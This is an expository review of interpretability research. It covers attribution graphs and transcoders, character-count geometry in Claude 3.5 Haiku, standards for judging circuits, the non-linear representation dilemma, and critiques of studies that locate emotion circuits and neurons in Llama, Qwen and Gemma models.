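MLP(x) ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + b

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is the vector it adds. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation, whereas a transcoder stands in for a computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature at one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs, so a feature that persists doesn't have to appear again at every layer.

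Researchers then replace the MLPs with transcoders and freeze the attention weights and normalisation at their values for one prompt, which makes the paths between features linear. If an earlier feature has strength 2 and its vector has a dot product of 0.6 with the input weights of a later feature, the earlier feature adds 1.2 to the later one's input. An attribution graph has features as nodes and these contributions as edges. Researchers trace the graph backwards from a target, usually the score of the next token, and drop the weakest nodes and edges.

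An attribution graph can miss anything that the transcoders fail to reproduce. It also doesn't show why a head attended to a particular token, because the method treats the attention weights as fixed.

### Tracing four probes

A graph traced back from the next token may not explain a concept that the model represents but doesn't mention. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a report that quotes a toxic message and continues with the word "removed". A graph for "removed" may not show how the model recognised the toxicity. They therefore trace the graph back from a probe's score instead and change nothing else.

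They computed mean-difference directions for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, from 5,000 texts per class. For each concept they chose the layer where the average score of positive examples rose most steeply. They then built two graphs for each prompt, one for the probe score and one for the next token, and removed the features found only in the probe graph, only in the token graph, or in both. These are the average probe scores for Gemma, with the share of prompts whose next token changed in brackets:

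| Concept | Nothing removed | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

The last column contradicts Palit and colleagues' conclusion that representing a concept and producing a token rely on non-overlapping circuits. For toxicity, removing about 166 shared features lowered the score slightly more than removing about 190 probe-only ones. For truthfulness, the shared features account for most of the score, and removing them also changed two thirds of the tokens.

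The contrast between the middle columns partly follows from the method. A feature counts as token-only because it contributes too little to the probe score to appear in the probe graph, so removing it should barely affect that score. The result still confirms that the graphs predict what happens when features are removed. But the reported tests don't include removing the same number of random active features, which would show how easily the next token changes. The token-only sets were also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets.

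The replication on Llama is less clean than claimed. The truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate at the chosen layer, and removing its roughly 11 probe-only features had no measurable effect. For sentiment, removing the probe-only features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. The new score is about five times as far from zero, although Palit and colleagues describe the change as a reduction in magnitude.

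Palit and colleagues also predicted a probe's accuracy at each layer from 35 properties of its graphs, such as how densely the features are connected. In Gemma, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the actual accuracies, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer. Most of that gap comes from differences between the concepts' average accuracies. After they subtracted those averages, the correlation was 0.59 for the baseline and 0.93 for the graph properties.

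Neighbouring layers also have very similar graphs, so the cross-validation could leak information by putting one layer in the training set and the next in the test set. When a whole concept was left out to avoid this leak, the correlation stayed at 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning in Gemma, but ranged from −0.74 to 0.48 in Llama. The accuracies are also for LDA-corrected directions, while the graphs trace the uncorrected mean differences.

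The graphs are most useful for showing what a probe responds to. Two features in Gemma's first layer contributed much of the toxicity score, and they responded to insults about mental capacity and to expletives and slurs. The toxicity probe therefore relies heavily on offensive words, even though its training pairs were toxic and polite versions of the same sentence. One feature in the reasoning graphs responded to questions that compare two options, such as "formal or casual". It appeared for 71 reasoning prompts and for none of the simple factual questions, so the reasoning probe may partly detect the form of the question.

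The feature descriptions need checking. In the toxicity analysis, one first-layer feature supposedly detects expletives and slurs, but the same feature appears for 87 of 100 film reviews, where Palit and colleagues describe it as detecting review style.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

When a model represents a concept as a single direction, the probe direction is a natural target for circuit tracing. Claude 3.5 Haiku does not represent the length of a line of text this way, so Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) had to work out its geometry and its circuit together in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

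A linear probe predicted the character count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, even though the model appears to represent the count in several dimensions rather than along a single direction. When the researchers averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components held 95% of their variance. A curve can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable without the very large activations that a straight line would need for long lines.

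Removing this six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. As a control, the researchers removed random subspaces of the same size. In one prompt, they replaced the part of the activations that encoded the true count of 42 with the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line.

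The curve also lets an attention head compare two numbers. Suppose that counts and line widths both lie on a circle, with 2 degrees per character, and that a head's query and key matrices rotate counts forward by 5 characters. The dot product of count i and width k is then

cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

The dot product is largest when exactly 5 characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 80 characters wide. If each number were just a position along one direction, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak near the end of the line.

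Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. In the residual stream, the cosine between the probe directions for a count and a width was at most about 0.25, and it was highest when the two numbers were equal. Multiplying the directions by one head's query and key matrices raised the highest cosine to close to 1 and shifted it to counts slightly below the width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break as the current line fills up.

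One such head isn't enough to tell how many characters remain, because its output is similar for 5 and 17. When the researchers projected the heads' outputs onto probe directions for the number of characters remaining, each head's output varied most over a different range. The sum of three heads' outputs distinguished all the values.

Several heads also build the count together. The output of each important head in layer 0 lies nearly on a straight line, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added. A head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention on the line break gives a rough count of tokens. The head's output converts this to characters at about four per token, with a correction for long or short tokens. Five heads in layer 0 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.93, and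 11 heads in the first two layers reached 0.97.

Some heads in the proposed circuit also attend to the symbols "@@" in listings of code changes, where they mark a new starting point. As expected from the circuit, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction, although the line's length stayed the same. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive ones came mostly from code, and the disruption correlated with how much of the heads' attention they drew away from the line break.

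Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They looked for a single counting direction and didn't expect the line width to be represented only at line breaks. Sparse features gave them the right variables to look for. Their account still leaves out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles words of more than one token.

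Reproducing the geometry isn't enough to reproduce the skill. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fine-tuned one model towards an idealised helix of character counts and another on the line-breaking task itself. The first misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average, and the second by 4.6.

The method is also harder to apply to fear than to line length. Researchers can calculate the exact line length in characters at every token, average the activations for each length, and change the length, but fear has no such scale.

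### Standards for a circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in GPT-2 small for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Researchers measure faithfulness by replacing the output of every component outside the circuit and checking how much of the model's score remains:

faithfulness = (S(circuit) − S(nothing)) / (S(model) − S(nothing))

S(nothing) is the score after replacing every component's output. In the three-head example, with replacements from the calm text, a circuit containing only head A has a faithfulness of 3/3, or 100%. A circuit containing heads A and B has a faithfulness of 5/3, or 167%, because it leaves out the head that cancels B.

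A complete circuit also behaves like the model when researchers remove the same circuit parts from both. Suppose the model had a backup head that added 3 only when head A was missing. A circuit containing only head A would still be 100% faithful, but it would be incomplete, because removing A would lower the circuit's score to 0 and leave the model's at 3.

Minimality requires every component in the circuit to matter, at least once some of the others are removed. Without the backup head, the circuit with only A and the circuit with A, B and C both meet all three standards, so we can't use the standards to choose between them. B and C cancel out, but both count as mattering because removing C raises the score from 3 to 5, and removing B after that lowers it back to 3.

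Larger searches have found the same ambiguity. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues listed all the candidate explanations for very small networks that compute logical functions, and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and several algorithms could fit the same network. Chen and colleagues reported in 2026 that distinct circuits in language models can perform the same task. Palit and colleagues found that the probe graphs also varied between prompts, although the most predictive features recurred 6 to 21 times as often as random ones. This comparison overstates the graphs' consistency, because features have to recur fairly often to predict anything.

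A faithfulness score also depends on what researchers put in place of the removed outputs. If the example also had a head D that contributed 4 on every text, frightening texts would score 7 and calm ones 4. Replacing the removed outputs with zero would give head A a faithfulness of 3/7, or 43%. Replacing them with outputs from the calm text would give it (7 − 4)/(7 − 4), or 100%. The two replacements test different claims, because head D contributes to the total score but not to the difference between frightening and calm texts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 that published faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such choices.

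Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size helps to interpret its score. If 3 of 100 random circuits do at least as well, the usual estimate of the p-value is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Random circuits, like random directions, are easy to beat, and a circuit made of the most active components would be a stronger baseline.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi and colleagues turned the standards into formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Circuits that programmers had built into a model by hand met the standards well, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

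The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods for finding circuits. It covers four tasks and five models, and it scores faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes so that a method can't rank first because of one favourable size. Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. In a separate part of the benchmark, which tests methods for locating a variable inside an activation, a supervised search for directions did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. This is a reason not to assume that sparse features are the right units, though it doesn't settle how well transcoders work in attribution graphs.

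### The non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers can also start from a hypothetical algorithm and look for its variables in the network. For the name-completion task, the algorithm could have one internal variable that records which of the two people is giving something away. They train an invertible map φ that turns each activation into new coordinates and reserves some of them for this variable. They copy the reserved coordinates from one sentence's activation into another's, convert the result back into an activation, and let the network continue. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If it is high, many researchers conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

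Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this limit, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it perfectly, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
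4. The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Because each activation belongs to only one input, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After the swap, the map can return an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network. A powerful probe that learns the task creates the same problem, but here it affects interventions, which researchers often use to rule that problem out.

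Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, a nonlinear map reached near-perfect accuracy on the name task even when the weights were random. It also fitted the algorithm to trained models too small to learn the task, though less accurately. In the largest model, a linear map came close to perfect accuracy only after full training. In a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, linear maps found the algorithm's variables in the early layers but not in the third. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared.

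A nonlinear map can find variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, which a linear map may miss, but it may also find variables that the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there are independent reasons to expect a linear encoding. Otherwise, they suggest weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, but they know of no principled way to do so.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but disputes its importance. It argues that a network that matches an algorithm on known inputs implements it only in a minimal sense, and that a good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs. For example, if a model has an algorithm for checking whether a price lies between two numbers, the explanation should still hold when the currency changes from dollars to lira. A map that merely looks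 up inputs can't be expected to generalize in this way.

Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply. Their nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training, but it generalised to new sentences with familiar names. A random test set would therefore not have revealed the problem. As with probes, researchers have to hold out whole groups of related texts.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, which makes linear maps a reasonable default. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers are looking for, much as patching can activate a normally dormant direction. With a more flexible map, the grammatical gender of a subject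 appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network a variable is represented.

To test a proposed fear variable, researchers could fit a linear map on stories about some kinds of danger, then swap the variable's value between stories about other kinds. If the swaps worked equally well on an untrained copy of the model, the variable would come from the map, not from what the model learned.

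## Emotion circuits in Llama and Qwen

A model can correctly label a letter as furious and still answer it calmly, so finding the components it uses to recognise emotion may reveal little about those it uses to express emotion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious attempt to find an emotion circuit in an open model. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, they searched the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the neurons and attention heads that make it express anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust in its writing.

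### From an instruction to a direction

The SEV (Scenario–Event with Valence) dataset contains 160 neutral scenarios from eight areas of everyday life, such as work and travel. Each scenario has a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, for a total of 480 events. GPT-4o-mini wrote them and was told not to use explicit emotion words. A second set of the same size, written the same way, served as the test set.

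The researchers gave the model each event once for each of six emotions, with an instruction such as "Always reply in anger". GPT-4o-mini judged that the style of the reply matched the emotion in 98.85% of cases. In those cases, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, after every attention and MLP sublayer. For each event, they subtracted the average over the six emotions from the activations for each emotion. They then averaged each emotion's differences over events and scaled the resulting vector to length 1. The subtraction removes the effect of the event, as it removes the effect of the topic in Claude's emotion vectors.

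The remaining difference comes from the emotion word in the instruction, the only word that differs between the prompts. The direction may therefore encode an instruction to sound angry rather than anger in the text. The paper's own results suggest this too, since a linear probe separated the six emotions perfectly as early as layer 0. By then the last token has been through only one attention sublayer, which is enough to copy information about the word "anger" from the instruction but hardly enough to work out the tone of a reply.

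The later directions do affect what the model writes. When the researchers dropped the instruction and added a direction in layers 11 to 20, 91.22% of replies to the test events had the intended emotion. But adding an internal copy of the instruction "reply in anger" would also produce angry replies, so this result doesn't distinguish the two interpretations. The case for a general anger mechanism would be much stronger if directions computed from angry texts, without any instruction, pointed the same way and led to the same components.

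### Ranking neurons and heads

Wang and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons in each layer by how much each directly adds to the score along the emotion direction, averaged over the successful replies. They set the output of one attention head to zero at a time and measured how far that score fell.

They then removed the top k neurons or heads from every layer at once, with the instruction still in place, and added up the change in score over all layers. In Llama, the score dropped sharply with two to four neurons removed per layer and then levelled off, while removing a few heads per layer produced most of the effect of removing heads. Without the instruction, adding each component's typical change for the emotion raised the score in the same pattern. Randomly chosen components had almost no effect, averaged over ten draws.

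These tests measure the same score that the researchers used to pick the components. Suppose four neurons contribute 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 to the anger score. Removing the top two directly lowers the score by 8, whether or not the score is related to the reply. Removing a random pair would barely change it, because thousands of other neurons contribute almost nothing. The test events were new, so the result shows that the ranking carries over to other events. The researchers could also have had the replies judged after the removal, which would have tested whether the model needs these neurons to write an angry sentence; the score alone doesn't show this.

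The total also exaggerates the effect of a single removal. The residual stream carries a change in an early layer into later layers, so the sum over layers can count the same change many times.

### Assembling the circuit

To decide how many components each sublayer should supply, the researchers nudged one sublayer's output along its emotion direction and measured the effect on the model's final activation. They scored the final activation along a reference direction, the average of the directions from layers 21 to 25. The sublayer's influence is

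change in the final score / size of the nudge

The circuit for each emotion is allotted 560 components, an average of ten for each of the 56 sublayers. Every sublayer gets a minimum number, and the rest are divided among the sublayers in proportion to their influence. Each sublayer contributes its top-ranked neurons or heads.

To use the circuit, they removed the instruction and shifted each component by its average change for the emotion. These are the percentages of test-event replies that matched the target emotion. The circuit figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct use shifts twice the normal size.

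| Emotion | Llama, instruction | Llama, steering | Llama, circuit | Qwen, instruction | Qwen, steering | Qwen, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100.0 | 93.3 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 0.6 | 18.3 |
| Sadness | 99.8 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 87.3 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
| Happiness | 97.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Fear | 99.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Surprise | 97.5 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
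| Disgust | 99.4 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 3.7 | 100.0 |
| Average | 99.0 | 91.2 | 99.7 | 91.7 | 32.5 | 66.2 |

In Llama, the circuit succeeded 99.65% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction itself. It failed in about 10 of 2,880 replies, compared with 30 for the instruction. Nearly two thirds of the circuit's lead over steering comes from surprise, where the circuit always succeeded and steering had a success rate of 67.71%.

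The comparison with steering doesn't show that choosing the right components caused the improvement. Steering changed the residual stream in ten layers, by about 14% of the activation's length in each, while the circuit method changed components in all 28. Wang and colleagues didn't match the total size of the two changes or, as Sadeghi and Becker did for truthfulness and sentiment, compare the methods at equal side effects. The judge rated only the tone of a reply, so an outburst that ignored the event could count as a success.

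The circuits for different emotions had an average overlap of 0.056 in their neurons and 0.454 in their heads. Wang and colleagues conclude that neurons are specific to an emotion while attention heads form pathways that emotions share. But much of the difference may be chance, because Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 MLP neurons per layer and only 24 heads. If the budget were spread evenly, two random circuits would share

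10 × 10 / 24 ≈ 4.2

of their ten heads in each layer, an overlap of 42%. For neurons, the same calculation gives 0.12%. By this measure the heads overlap about as much as random ones would, and the neurons overlap nearly 50 times as much. If overlap instead means the number of shared heads divided by the number that appear in either circuit, chance would give about 26%. Even then, the neurons exceed chance by far more than the heads do.

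### How the claim of a circuit holds up

The main gap is that the researchers amplify the circuit's components but don't run them alone. When they shift 560 components, the rest of the model still runs and can respond to the added signal. Components outside the circuit might produce most of the angry writing, so the 99.65% is not a faithfulness score. To measure faithfulness, researchers could keep the instruction and replace the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over the six emotions. If the replies stayed angry, the circuit would be enough on its own. To test whether the circuit leaves out components that can also produce anger, they could replace only the circuit's outputs and check whether the anger disappears.

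The shifts may also push the model further than the instruction does. Suppose the instruction raises a head's output by 2, which raises a later neuron by 3. Shifting the head by 2 already raises the neuron by 3, and adding the neuron's own typical change of 3 brings the total to 6. This could explain why the circuit worked better than the instruction it came from.

The researchers also didn't test whether every component in the circuit is necessary. They fixed the circuit's size in advance, and it may include unnecessary components, especially since the effects in Llama levelled off after a few components per layer. They also didn't trace which neurons and heads pass the emotion to which others, so their result is closer to a ranked list of components than to a circuit like the one found for name completion in GPT-2 small.

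Their appendices don't fill these gaps. The random controls show that not just any components would raise the score, but Wang and colleagues report these controls only for the score, not for the text. A more direct test of the circuit would be to shift 560 random components in the same way and have the replies judged.

Their study is still more careful than many on steering. They kept emotion words out of the events, tested on new events, compared the chosen components with random ones, and published unfavourable results from a second model. They also showed that shifting 560 components makes Llama express any of six emotions in its writing without being told to, whether the event is good, neutral or bad. The list of components is not yet a circuit, but it is a good starting point for finding one.

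### Qwen2.5-7B

The results were much weaker in Qwen. Steering succeeded over 92% of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5% of the time for the four negative emotions. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions when researchers edit its activations. However, Qwen wrote angrily 95.8% of the time when instructed to, and the circuit produced disgust every time. Poorly chosen layers or steering strengths could also explain the failures, and testing several of each would help show which explanation is right.

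The circuit's success in Qwen also depended on whether the event was good or bad. It produced sadness after 96% of the bad events but only 32% of the good ones, and anger after 39% of the bad events and 8% of the good ones. It produced happiness after all of the good events but only 60% of the bad ones. These differences are hard to reconcile with the claim that the emotion mechanism is independent of context, at least in Qwen.

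The effects of removing neurons didn't level off either, although Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as the same as in Llama. From 2 to 512 neurons per layer, each doubling lowered the anger score by about another 90 points, for a total drop of 837, so the score depended on many neurons instead of a handful. The top-ranked neurons still mattered more than random ones, since removing 512 random neurons per layer lowered the score by only 42 points.

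Removing one head per layer was barely specific to emotion. The drop averaged 107 points over the six emotions for the top-ranked head and 129 for a random one. When the researchers removed eight heads per layer, the average drop was 512 points for top-ranked heads and 323 for random ones. Adding the typical changes to heads distinguished top-ranked heads from random ones much better. With one head per layer, the average rise was 43 points for the top-ranked head and 1 point for a random one.

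### Recognising emotions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) studied emotion recognition in ten models from five families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used short texts in which people described an event that had made them feel one of 13 emotions. A typical text, "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler", is labelled as pride. Each model saw two worked examples and then had to name the writer's emotion in one word. Even the smallest models agreed with the writer about 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for human readers and 7% for guessing.

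The researchers analysed only the texts that a model labelled correctly. Linear probes on the last token improved up to the middle layers and barely improved after that. In Llama-3.2-1B, the improvement stopped around layer 10 of 16. A probe with one hidden layer did much better than the linear probes in the early layers, but it also peaked around layer 10.

They then patched activations from a text about one emotion into a run on a text about another, and counted how often the answer changed to the first emotion. Patching the residual stream of Llama-3.2-1B had no effect in early layers and usually succeeded from about layer 10 onwards. The success in later layers is partly inevitable, because the last token's final activation determines the answer. Patching attention and MLP outputs separately was more informative. Attention outputs transferred the emotion mainly in layers 9 to 11, and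 MLP outputs did so slightly later. The same middle-layer peak appeared in all ten models, although the researchers had to patch five consecutive layers at a time because smaller patches had too little effect on larger models.

Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed attention outputs around layer 10. Removing them in later layers, even at every token, made little difference. The last token also began to attend to emotionally important words in the middle layers. Attention in these layers therefore seems to collect the evidence for the emotion, and the MLPs that follow process it.

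The choice of texts limits what the probes show, because the correct label is also the word the model is about to produce. The middle layers might be where the model settles on an answer to any question of this form. Tak and colleagues partly addressed this by asking for the first word of each text instead. Patching then worked best in the final layers, so layers 9 to 11 don't determine every answer. But copying a word requires no judgement, so asking for the topic of each event would be a closer comparison.

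Tak and colleagues also looked for appraisals, the judgements about a situation that psychologists associate with emotions. For example, people are more likely to feel anger if they blame somebody else for a bad event, and guilt if they blame themselves. The writers of the texts had rated their own events for pleasantness, how responsible another person was, and 21 other properties. The researchers fitted a linear probe for each appraisal and removed the part of its weights that the other appraisals' weights could account for. They then scaled the remainder to a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream.

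At layer 9 of Llama-3.2-1B, adding pleasantness produced more answers of joy and pride. Adding the responsibility of others produced more anger, and subtracting it produced more guilt. Combined changes also had the effects that psychological theory predicts. More pleasantness with less responsibility of others produced pride but no longer joy, while less of both produced guilt and fear but not anger. Interventions at earlier layers caused implausible changes, and those at later layers had little effect.

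These interventions are better evidence than the similarity Tak and colleagues also report between the appraisal and emotion probes. Both sets of probes were trained on the same texts, and the writers rated joyful events as pleasant, so their weights would probably be similar however the model arrived at its answers. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may only correlate with emotions in the model, not cause them.

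### Emotion without emotion words

Many texts in such studies name an emotion or use words closely tied to one. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 scenes that convey eight emotions only through events and behaviour, such as a table set for two beside an urn. He repeated the probing, patching and removal experiments on six versions of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

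Probes that distinguished emotional from neutral scenes reached an AUC of almost 1 within the first 38% of the layers in all six models. Equally detailed neutral scenes scored low, so the probes didn't just detect vivid writing. Probes for the eight emotions reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99. These may be too high, because each emotion had four scenes on each of three topics, and ordinary cross-validation puts scenes on the same topic in both the training and test sets. A cleaner test, which trained the probes on texts with emotion words and tested them on the new scenes, gave AUCs of 0.81 to 0.94, which vocabulary alone can't explain.

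Keeman also concludes from patching that models detect emotional importance separately from identifying the emotion. He counts a patch as successful if it causes a shift towards the source text's emotion. Patching an activation from a text about a different emotion succeeded in all 17 pairs, while patching from a text about the same emotion succeeded up to 87.5% of the time. He argues that the patch must have conveyed only that the text was emotional. But by his definition of success, patching from a text about a different emotion did transfer the particular emotion, which contradicts his conclusion.

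### Emotion neurons

Another approach looks for neurons that respond selectively to one emotion. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have "Emotion Neurons"?*, used nearly 294,000 generated dialogues, each about one of six emotions, to find such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and 70B. For every neuron, they measured how often it was active on each emotion's tokens, and scaled the six rates pₑ to add up to 1. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy,

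−Σ pₑ log pₑ

which is zero if a neuron is active for only one emotion.

The effects of removing the selected neurons varied widely across emotions and between models. In the 8B model, removing the disgust neurons cut accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. Removing the happiness neurons changed almost nothing, and removing the anger neurons slightly improved recognition of anger. In the 70B model, removing the surprise neurons lowered accuracy on surprise from 93.17% to 73.83%, but removing the disgust neurons had almost no effect on disgust.

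Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons compensate for the missing ones. Another possible explanation is that the neurons were selected by entropy, which measures selectivity rather than influence. A neuron that is active on one anger token in a thousand and on no other tokens has an entropy of zero. One that is active on 60% of anger tokens and 30% of the others has nearly the maximum entropy, but it may matter far more for recognising anger. Wang and colleagues' ranking avoids this problem by accounting for how strongly a neuron writes to an emotion direction, but it depends on having the right direction.

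*Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that ordinary removal of neurons can have counterintuitive effects, and proposed an adaptive method to make the results more consistent. Models that process sound or images have given clearer results. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, a 2026 study of three such models, found that switching off the neurons for an emotion hurt recognition of that emotion more than recognition of the others, and that steering with them had the opposite effect.

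### Circuit studies from 2026

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, reports that small Llama and Qwen models process bad news in early layers and good news in middle to late ones. He patched activations from messages such as "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today" into runs on a neutral message about the same program, and did the same with good news. For each message, he recorded the layer where patching raised a positivity score the most. The effect peaked at 14 to 27% of the models' depth for bad news and at 53 to 66% for good news.

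The early peak for bad news may come from this definition. Patching in bad news should lower the positivity score, so if the changes at four successive layers were 0, −1, −2 and −3, the maximum would be at the first layer, where patching did nothing. Using the absolute value of the change would avoid this. A second problem arises if the patch covered every token, as the description suggests. The rest of the run would then be identical to the run on the original message, so patching would have the same effect at every layer.

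The study's check for whether the model responds only to topic is sounder. In 69 to 85% of pairs, good news raised the score relative to the neutral message and bad news lowered it. If the model responded only to topic, both would have moved the score in the same direction. The words "accepted" and "rejected" could still account for the difference.

In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used pictures to vary the emotion instead of naming it in the instruction. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B, which takes images as well as text, the same neutral text with either an emotional picture or a version of that picture edited to be neutral. The difference in activations therefore can't encode an instruction to express an emotion, although it may include other traces of the editing.

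The resulting directions changed the emotions in the model's descriptions most when added in layers 16 to 22. Zhang and colleagues then patched individual heads to find which moved the attention output towards these directions, and used gradients to find earlier neurons that affected what those heads attend to. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they therefore propose specific connections. They conclude that heads in the middle layers are specific to certain emotions, while those in deeper layers are shared across all of them.

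Strengthening the selected heads and neurons improved the model's performance on emotion-understanding tests. This links the components to the model's output and not just to a score along a direction. But the experiment again amplified the components, so it doesn't show whether the proposed circuit could produce the descriptions alone. The results also may not apply to text-only models, because part of the circuit moves information from the image to the text.

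Attribution graphs can trace more of the connections. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds one for distress in Gemma 3 27B, using ordinary MLP neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features. The graph contains neurons that respond to distress and apology. However, another language model had selected the candidate neurons that fit those descriptions, so their presence is not independent evidence that the graph explains distress.

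None of these studies tested whether a model uses the same components to recognise an emotion and to express it. Researchers could test this by replacing the outputs of Wang and colleagues' 560 anger components in Llama-3.2-3B with averages while the model labels the texts that Tak and colleagues used. If the model still recognised anger but no longer gave angry replies, the two tasks would rely on different components. There is reason to expect at least some separation, because in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion are nearly perpendicular.
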